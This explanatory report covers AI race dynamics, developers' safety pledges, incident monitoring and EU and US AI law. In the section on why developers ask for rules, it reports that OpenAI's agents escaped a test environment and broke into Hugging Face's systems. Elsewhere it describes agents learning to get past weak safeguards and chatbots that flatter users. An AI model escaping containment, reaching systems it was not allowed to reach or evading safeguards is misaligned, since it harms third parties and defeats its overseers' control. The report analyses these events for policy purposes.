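Competition can also make firms too slow to release a product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it first. The first to release wins a lasting share of the market, so both may release too early. But if their systems are similar, each can wait for the other to find out whether the technology is safe. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from rushing to waiting for each other. When the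 risk is higher still, neither would release early even if they coordinated.

### One company's restraint and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a rule that applied to every developer might achieve. It models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable, and going slower gives safety research time to catch up.

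| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The gap arises because a racing developer needs a larger reduction in hazard to justify waiting. Under a common rule, the industry accepts another month of delay if it cuts the accumulated hazard by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A racing developer waits only if the cut is at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of developers, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three developers, *κ* =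 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, this threshold is about 8.3%, or 33 times the industry's.

If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule and the other two respond as they like, those two slow down only a little. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve.

These numbers illustrate an argument and do not measure the real industry. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and then chose *κ* to produce that result. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule still cuts it to 3.8%, but competition for the prize explains less of the difference.

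Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without a rule. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, and the danger grows as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of safety research. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, even a selfish leader pauses to protect its own future profits. In between, either racing or restraint can persist. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide progress, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

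### What kept sharing alive on simulated farms

Competition may also change which goals survive. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated 100 farms, each run by an AI agent that followed a short written constitution. Half grew barley and half grew hops, so a farm had to trade with a partner to make beer. The farm then gave some of its beer to humans and invested the rest in expansion.

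In each of 100 rounds, new farms replaced 40 old ones. Each new farm copied the constitution of an existing farm, and was more likely to copy a farm that had invested more. A farm that gave away half its beer therefore spread half as fast as one that produced the same amount and kept everything. The agents also revised their constitutions after each round, so a commitment to humans could fade as they added notes on which seeds grew best.

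Chassang started every farm in a simulation with the same rule and ran each version ten times.

| Starting rule | Beer given to humans | Share of all beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give humans half | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't share | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Also refuse farms that aren't selective about their own partners | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Same, but relax the rules when sharing becomes rare | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

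Selfish farms soon outgrew farms that always shared. Refusing to trade with selfish farms worked better, because a selfish farm could not make beer by itself. The EU's import rule puts similar pressure on foreign meat producers. But when strict farms were in the minority, they kept giving away beer and turning down partners, which hastened their decline. The flexible rule did best throughout, though sharing declined under it too.

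The agents could read each other's constitutions before trading, while a company's real priorities are much harder to inspect. Chassang also compares AI agents with bacteria. An agent that repeatedly encounters weak safeguards may learn to get around them and pass the method on in text or code, as bacteria exposed to low doses of antibiotics become resistant and pass on plasmids.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

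In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted a voluntary policy that set safeguards for each level of AI capability. Regardless of what its rivals did, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

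On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety promise that could have required it to pause AI development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. The company therefore gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

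Anthropic (2026) also blamed ambiguous evidence. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help.

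Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every leading competitor can already make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race where even one leading competitor cannot make that argument, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

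Anthropic's new approach resembles Chassang's flexible rule, and a conditional promise may last longer than one that is too hard for its maker to keep. But the simulated farms could punish selfish neighbours by refusing to trade with them, whereas Anthropic's policy does not penalise careless rivals.

Some critics had expected the change. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of weakening its promises. The policy's own list of changes partly supports that charge. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the time between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance. In May 2025, the month it activated safeguards at that level, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats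 that the level's security standard had to cover. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some are sensible. For instance, it said that the three-month schedule had led to rushed testing.

A board member defended the 2026 revision by saying that Anthropic should not tie itself to the mast, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But the purpose of such a promise is to bind the company in advance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that tests for danger lose much of their value if a developer can't hold back when the tests find danger.

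### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to set up internal safety controls and a team to check that they work, to use an outside auditor, and to have a board committee oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It does not limit how fast companies develop AI or require them to publish what the auditors find.

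Audits could push companies to spend more on safety, but Gan expects companies to respond partly by developing AI faster. In the model, if every developer raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If developers also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%.

The FDA's 2013 request on growth promoters was voluntary too, but once a company changed a drug's label, the law required every farmer who used the drug to follow the new label. The Accord has no such mechanism and says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

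In Gan's model, adding a voluntary promise about speed would not help much. Once every developer had slowed to the common pace, each would gain by speeding up again, so the promise would not hold.

### The race with China as an argument against regulation

While making these promises, some developers also warned governments against rules that might slow them down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both answered a US government request for advice on AI policy. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

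Politicians used the same argument. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped US states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters said the country would lose the race to China without it. The moratorium did not become law. The companies' letters show what they wanted officials to believe, but not whether the letters changed any votes.

Abiri replies that a lead in AI doesn't last long enough to justify giving up safety rules, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Supporters of racing could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, since a country with a narrow lead can lose it through a short delay. The disagreement is about how much a lead of a few months is worth. It is worth little if rivals can soon copy the technology, but it could be worth a great deal if the leader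 can use its AI to build better AI and pull further ahead.

The argument against acting alone is much weaker for slow harms than for catastrophes. China's ban on colistin in animal feed reduced resistance in its own people, even though farmers elsewhere kept using the drug. Similarly, a country that limited flattering chatbots would protect its own users, whatever Chinese companies sold at home. Acting alone would give less protection against a catastrophe, because one that began in another country could still spread.

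Opponents of AI rules also warn about their cost, as Cyanamid did about a feed ban in 1977. At a summit in Paris in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Abiri cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness, though AI may be different. More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and later described the cost as reasonable.

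OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if its rules were too strict, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. Farmers could not have made the same threat, because they can't move their farms.

Opponents of farm antibiotic bans demanded proof of harm and found eminent scientists to dispute the evidence. AI developers may have less need for such scientists because they control much of the evidence themselves, including evidence of what their unreleased models can do. *The Race to AGI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, accuses AI developers of spreading doubt and undermining research that might slow them down. This accusation fits some companies' lobbying better than it fits their public statements about risk, which have often been alarming.

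### Why developers ask for rules

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower progress in capabilities while safety research catches up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support.

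OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established".

Critics of the July statement suspected that large companies wanted rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford. The AI Daily Brief lists other complaints, including that the statement was naive about China and that it was odd for companies to ask Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

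Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model addresses the last complaint. A company that is unwilling to slow down alone may still sincerely want a rule that slows everyone, because the rule removes the penalty for restraint. Swedish farmers asked for a ban on growth promoters in similar circumstances. The company may also be acting out of self-interest, since the rule could keep out new competitors. Its support is more convincing if the rule would restrict its own most advanced models and if the company still supports the rule after legislators have written the details.

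A serious incident can also lead a developer to pause some work without a law requiring it, though apparently not for long. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By early September it had released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model.

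### How competition can make AI safer

A business that uses AI to handle its accounts or customer records has good reason to prefer a reliable model. Developers can therefore win customers by making their products safer, and a company that sincerely cares about safety can also profit from it. Fortune (2026) observes that Amodei's warnings about AI suit Anthropic's brand, and that the company's constitution for Claude helps distinguish the model from its competitors.

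Rivals may also copy good practice, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. These voluntary frameworks later helped to shape laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The race to the top led companies to publish policies and adopt safeguards that were feasible for them, but it did not preserve the promise to pause. By keeping that promise, Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers.

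Customers reward safety only where they can see it. A business customer notices when a chatbot invents a legal case, but can't easily tell whether a model would resist human control in the future. Customers may even prefer the less safe product, as many people in Ibrahim and colleagues' test preferred the flattering chatbot.

Liability could help by making developers pay for harm to others. In Choi and colleagues' model, a single firm releases its product at the right time if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. So a developer that keeps a quarter of a product's value as profit should pay for a quarter of the damage. With two firms this isn't enough, because each still gains by releasing first. No developer can pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit may do little to deter it from risking a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets.

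### Few companies, fast change and public warnings

Millions of farmers used antibiotics, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, which should make an agreement easier to reach and check. The FDA's request and Denmark's phase-out both worked through a small number of companies. Each AI developer would also bear a noticeable share of the industry's losses from a catastrophe, while one farmer's share of the damage from resistance was negligible. But rivals who meet to agree on how fast to work could face scrutiny under competition law, and Gan notes that even the Accord's meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

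AI also changes much faster than farming did. Regulators had decades to study growth promoters that hardly changed, and they still struggled to act. Anthropic's laboratory trial could not keep up with the company's models. Its policies change quickly too, and it lists three further versions in the three months after it dropped the promise to pause. A law that names particular tests or models could be out of date before it takes effect.

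AI developers publicly warn about their own product, which is the most unusual difference from the antibiotic case. Thomas Jukes, who helped discover the growth effect at Lederle, spent decades insisting that antibiotics in feed were safe. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI could soon bring serious biological risks and complained of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus". Such warnings make it harder for the industry to claim later that nobody could have known. But they are mostly about sudden disasters. Developers have said much less about loneliness or lost skills, and evidence of those harms would have to come from studying their own customers.

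## Monitoring and legal limits for AI so far

Most public tracking of AI harm begins with a news story. A journalist reports that a chatbot, a driverless car or a hiring program has hurt someone, and an incident database adds the case. This works fairly well for sudden harms but misses most slow ones, because newspapers don't report small changes such as a user becoming slightly lonelier over a month.

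### Counting incidents

A nonprofit launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020. It invites anyone to submit a case, even one they doubt qualifies, and editors decide what to include. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al.) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. The database held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025 (Hoffmann, 2025, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*).

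Reported AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the database and is cited in Williams and Scurrell's *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). Totals for past years change as the database grows (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025). Williams and Scurrell take the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it, but the counts alone can't show that because they don't account for how many people use AI.

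The number of reported incidents is *R* = *U* × *h* × *p*, where *U* is the number of users, *h* is harms per user and *p* is the share of harms that somebody reports. The database records only *R*. If reports double while users triple, reports per user fall by a third. The reason may be that AI has become safer, or that journalists have lost interest in a familiar kind of failure. For a gradual loss of skill, *p* is close to zero, so *R* stays near zero even if *h* is large.

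Hoffmann notes that the database overrepresents incidents that attract journalists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's reports, shows that the AI systems involved were most often tools for making deepfake videos. Hoffmann leaves out how AI companions affect relationships and how overreliance on AI affects education, because these effects rarely appear as separate incidents.

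Editors of the AI Incident Database have trouble recording even well-documented harms that last for years. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused families of fraud. Paeth and colleagues could not tell exactly when the harm began, because nobody knows when officials introduced the algorithm's faulty parts. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. The editors could have listed the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. They find harms hardest to analyse when they are spread across thousands of people and may not be visible in any one person.

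The database also has a tight budget. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) offers sponsors from the AI compliance industry direct input into the database's development. These firms sell help with AI risks, so they have a commercial interest in what counts as an incident.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has automated the same kind of work. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort the AI stories into incidents, where AI caused harm; hazards, where it plausibly could; and everything else. In early December 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,500 entries, including a forecast that AI might make property and gold prices collapse and a plan to put a data centre in orbit.

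The OECD measures AI incidents as a share of AI news. According to its website, that share has fallen, but a conference talk, *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), called it stable. Neither figure measures risk per user. More news stories about AI companies' stock prices, for example, would lower the share even if the technology were just as harmful as before.

The OECD's software normally adds articles to an entry for only four days after an event, so a slow harm can appear only once it produces an event. On 1 December 2026 the monitor listed a lawsuit by parents from eight US states, who allege that Google's Gemini tools in schools erode critical thinking. Millions of students use these tools, but the monitor shows one incident, dated to the lawsuit.

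### Reporting duties and company data

Some laws require companies to report their own incidents. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, providers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. The duty applies once the provider has found a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider would rarely find such a link between its system and one user's loneliness. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a similar duty to report to the European Commission.

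California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law mainly covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Loneliness caused by a chatbot would not meet this definition, even if it affected a million Californians. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to report algorithmic discrimination, as Paeth and colleagues note, but the state postponed it before it took effect.

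Developers have much better data and publish some of it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. OpenAI gave a similar figure for users who seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. Anthropic reported the same year that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional support, advice or companionship.

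These figures are at least based on a known number of users or conversations. But each company chose what to measure and when to publish, and outsiders can't check the results against the conversations. The figures also don't show whether the chatbot left anyone better or worse off. A company can't see what happens after a user closes the app, or whether the same person also uses a rival's chatbot.

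Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy and misuse, and only 9% of small firms did. Another study found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

### Joining use to outcomes

No public programme tracks AI use alongside its effects in the way that Denmark's DANMAP tracks antibiotic use alongside resistance. Such a programme would need records of how people use AI, measures of outcomes such as loneliness or skill at tasks done without AI, and repeated samples of the same populations.

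Following the same individuals would make small changes much easier to detect. To reliably detect a change of 0.05 standard deviations in average loneliness, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each of two separate surveys. If they surveyed the same people twice, they would need only 1 − *ρ* times that number, where *ρ* is the correlation between people's first and second scores. With a correlation of 0.7, about 1,900 people would be enough. Some would drop out, so the programme would also need new recruits.

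A national survey alone could show that loneliness was rising but not whether AI was responsible. To determine the cause, researchers would need to know how much each participant used AI, ideally from company records, because people remember their own use poorly. Even with those data, they would need some trials that assigned AI use at random.

### Three proposals from October 2026

Williams and Scurrell argue that developers test AI as if every user were a healthy adult. They propose outside evaluation for six age groups, from early childhood to over 65, based on five traits that change with age:

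- how well people understand what an AI system is
- how easily they can stop using it
- whether they are still learning the skill they hand over
- how much damage they could do by acting on its mistakes
- how likely it is to replace human company

Testers would first use simulated users to look for failures, and specialists such as child psychologists would investigate the failures they found. After release, evaluators would monitor each age group against its own baseline. Longer sessions might be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among teenagers, and an average across all users could hide the difference. For people aged 18 to 25, the proposal includes tracking how well they work without AI, which would measure the loss of skill directly.

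The proposal explains what to measure better than it explains how to prove harm. Williams and Scurrell say that four of the five traits raise the risk for people over 65, more traits than at any other age, but this is a count of categories rather than a measured rate of harm. They acknowledge that researchers have yet to validate the categories. Comparing age groups can also mislead. If 20-year-olds rely on AI more than 70-year-olds, the cause could be their age or the fact that they grew up with it, and only following both groups over time could separate the two. Monitoring by age also means learning users' ages, which could require identity checks.

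Li and colleagues want decisions about releasing a product to take long-term evidence into account. A developer would state which patterns of use it had tested, on whom, for how long and with which memory settings. A personal adviser that remembers its users would need more evidence than a tool for a single task. Simulated users could help find suspicious patterns, but only studies of real people could support claims about distress or dependence.

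This would stop a developer from presenting a test of single answers as proof that years of use are safe. The main difficulty is that developers replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it in February 2026, so a two-year study begun at its launch would have outlasted the model. Studies of features that persist across models, such as flattery or memory, would stay useful for longer. Li and colleagues accept that studies can't rule out every long-term harm before release, and suggest using reversible safeguards while better evidence develops.

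Li and colleagues also warn that safety monitoring must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. Someone has to keep and analyse months of private conversations to notice that a chatbot has been reinforcing a user's fears over that time. They propose consent, limited retention and controlled access for researchers. Those protections would reduce the loss of privacy, but requiring consent could bias the sample, because people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse.

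Researchers can study public posts instead of private conversations. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model selected 575,000 that seemed to describe AI harms or fears of them, and sorted these into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

The method can show a rise in reported harm within days. Posts about grief over a changed or discontinued AI companion jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again when it retired GPT-4o for good. Rowe and colleagues found no category for this kind of grief in the expert lists of AI harms they reviewed.

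The model also makes many errors. The researchers checked 50 selected posts and 50 rejected ones, and only 35 of the selected posts concerned AI harm. At that rate, more than 170,000 of the 575,000 selected posts are not about AI harm. The researchers report that the model caught 97% of relevant posts, but this holds only for a sample with equal numbers of selected and rejected posts. One of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. If that proportion held for all of the roughly 5 million rejected posts, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught closer to 80%. That estimate is very rough because it depends on a single post.

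Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. They never agreed to take part, although the researchers paraphrased the posts they published. Most importantly, people can post only about harms they have noticed, and someone who never learned to check a chatbot's reasoning may not notice that they lack the skill. Public posts are therefore better for finding questions than for measuring slow harm. They also let researchers rely less on developers' records, though this project was largely Google's and used a Google model.

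### What the EU bans and what it has delayed

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and most of these bans have applied since February 2025. They cover:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty in the same way
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile alone
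- scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- reading emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

The bans on manipulation and exploitation could apply to chatbots, and the Act's preamble recognises that such harm may accumulate over time. But a regulator must show that the harm is significant. Ibrahim and colleagues found a small difference in social satisfaction with a flattering chatbot, which would probably not qualify as significant harm even if it affected millions of people.

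The preamble to the EU AI Act justifies the bans mainly by appealing to values such as dignity, equality and privacy, so they rest less on measured harm than Denmark's avoparcin ban did. There is little evidence of their effect. The MIT AI Risk Initiative estimated that 3% of reported incidents would fall under the bans and 35% in the high-risk group, which suggests that the bans target a small part of what reaches the news. The estimate doesn't show whether the bans prevented anything, and many of the incidents happened outside Europe.

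High-risk uses of AI, including hiring, grading students and deciding on welfare benefits, remain legal but come with duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them. In November 2025 the Commission, citing late technical standards, had proposed to start most of them by December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products by August 2028. The delay also postpones the records that regulators could have used to judge whether the rules work.

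Companies may also avoid the high-risk category. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that they will split up or relabel products to escape stricter rules, and that this will move the harm elsewhere. Paz offers no data on how often this happens, but the concern is reasonable, since farmers relabelled growth promotion as disease prevention. Most companion chatbots fall outside the category without relabelling, because the high-risk list was not written with them in mind.

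Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes to it, and restrict or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which Hoffmann describes as a way to comply, asks developers to work out the ways serious risks could arise. The risks it singles out include harmful manipulation but not emotional dependence or loss of skill. The Commission could probably ask for internal studies of these slower harms, but the rules don't require developers to conduct such studies.

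### State laws on companion chatbots and AI therapy

Several US states have passed narrower laws. The table gives four early examples.

| State | In force since | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not claim that their AI can provide mental health care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | AI may not provide therapy, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative and some supporting work |
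| New York | November 2025 | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for suicidal users and remind people at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human |
| California | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for suicidal users and remind known minors every three hours to take a break |

The laws on companion chatbots followed reports of suicides. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over her son's death, campaigned for California's law. Illinois and Nevada extended to AI the older principle that people who offer therapy need training and a licence. All four states acted before the large French trial found that personal conversations with AI could make people lonelier.

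The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* criticises policy that defines harm through diagnoses such as depression or addiction, because such policy recognises harm only once someone is clinically ill. Suicide procedures have the same limit, although they may still save lives.

The three-hour reminders could in principle reduce dependence earlier, but they would reach few people, since average use in OpenAI and MIT's trial was only about five minutes a day. They make sense if harm begins only with very heavy use. If every extra minute does a little damage, most of the total harm could occur among people who never see a reminder. Radiation regulators have debated the same question for decades, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on AI and environmental health, and have generally assumed that even the smallest dose adds some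 risk of cancer. Nobody has enough data to tell which assumption fits chatbots.

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws reduced harm. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, that the company had more users or that its software got better at recognising distress. To judge the law, the state would also need the number of users and some record of what happened to those who were referred.

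The therapy laws may be easy to avoid. A company can call its product a wellness coach or a companion, and people can discuss their depression with a general-purpose chatbot that nobody advertises as a therapist. If users moved from an app designed for mental health to a general chatbot, the law might leave some of them worse off.

### Resilience or restriction?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic AI risks, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares his reasoning with the views of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

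In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They recommend whistleblower protection, early warning systems and mandatory reports of harmful events, which would help whether or not AI turns out to be very dangerous. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, arguing that this would concentrate power and that the restriction would fail as soon as someone leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

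The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal legislative process. Its main example is software security, where programs that find flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years and defenders have come to rely on them.

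This is a better argument against limiting who can have AI than against rules on how companies design chatbots. State legislatures passed the companion laws after reported deaths, and the laws apply to the companies whose products were involved. A review in Jotwell similarly argues that the argument does not extend to laws about harms AI is already causing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that if AI is a normal technology, gradual social harms such as growing inequality matter more than sudden catastrophes.

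The main reply is that society may not be able to recover from some harms. The Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* compares AI to PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals that ended up in people's blood. Around 1961, scientists at the manufacturer DuPont found signs that low doses enlarged rats' livers, but the company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The essay concludes that society has to limit such harms before they become permanent.

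How long a harm lasts can matter more than how likely it is. Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year and would prevent a suspected harm of $20 million a year, and researchers need five years to learn whether the harm is real. Over those five years, acting now costs $50 million, while waiting risks $100 million of harm. If the harm would stop as soon as it was discovered, acting early pays only when the harm is more than 50% likely to be real. If the harm would continue for another 20 years, waiting risks $500 million, and the threshold falls to 10%.

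In general, acting early is worthwhile when *p* > *kT*/(*h*(*T* + *L*)). Here *p* is the probability that the harm is real, *k* is the rule's yearly cost, *h* is the yearly harm, *T* is the time needed to find out whether the harm is real, and *L* is how long the harm continues afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows *p*, but researchers can study *L* separately, for example by testing whether doctors regain their skills after a month without AI.

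The comparison with PFAS exaggerates how permanent some AI harms are. A developer can change a chatbot quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update, but nobody can recall a chemical from the water supply. Withdrawing a product becomes harder once people depend on it. Rowe and colleagues recount that OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested its removal in August 2025, and needed another six months to retire it permanently. A profession that stopped training beginners would take much longer to recover, because new experts need years of practice and someone to teach them.

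Resilience also depends on noticing a harm in time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research and monitor how people use AI. They say progress is slow because the US government struggles to coordinate many agencies, and because burdens on AI companies are easier to justify than burdens on society at large.
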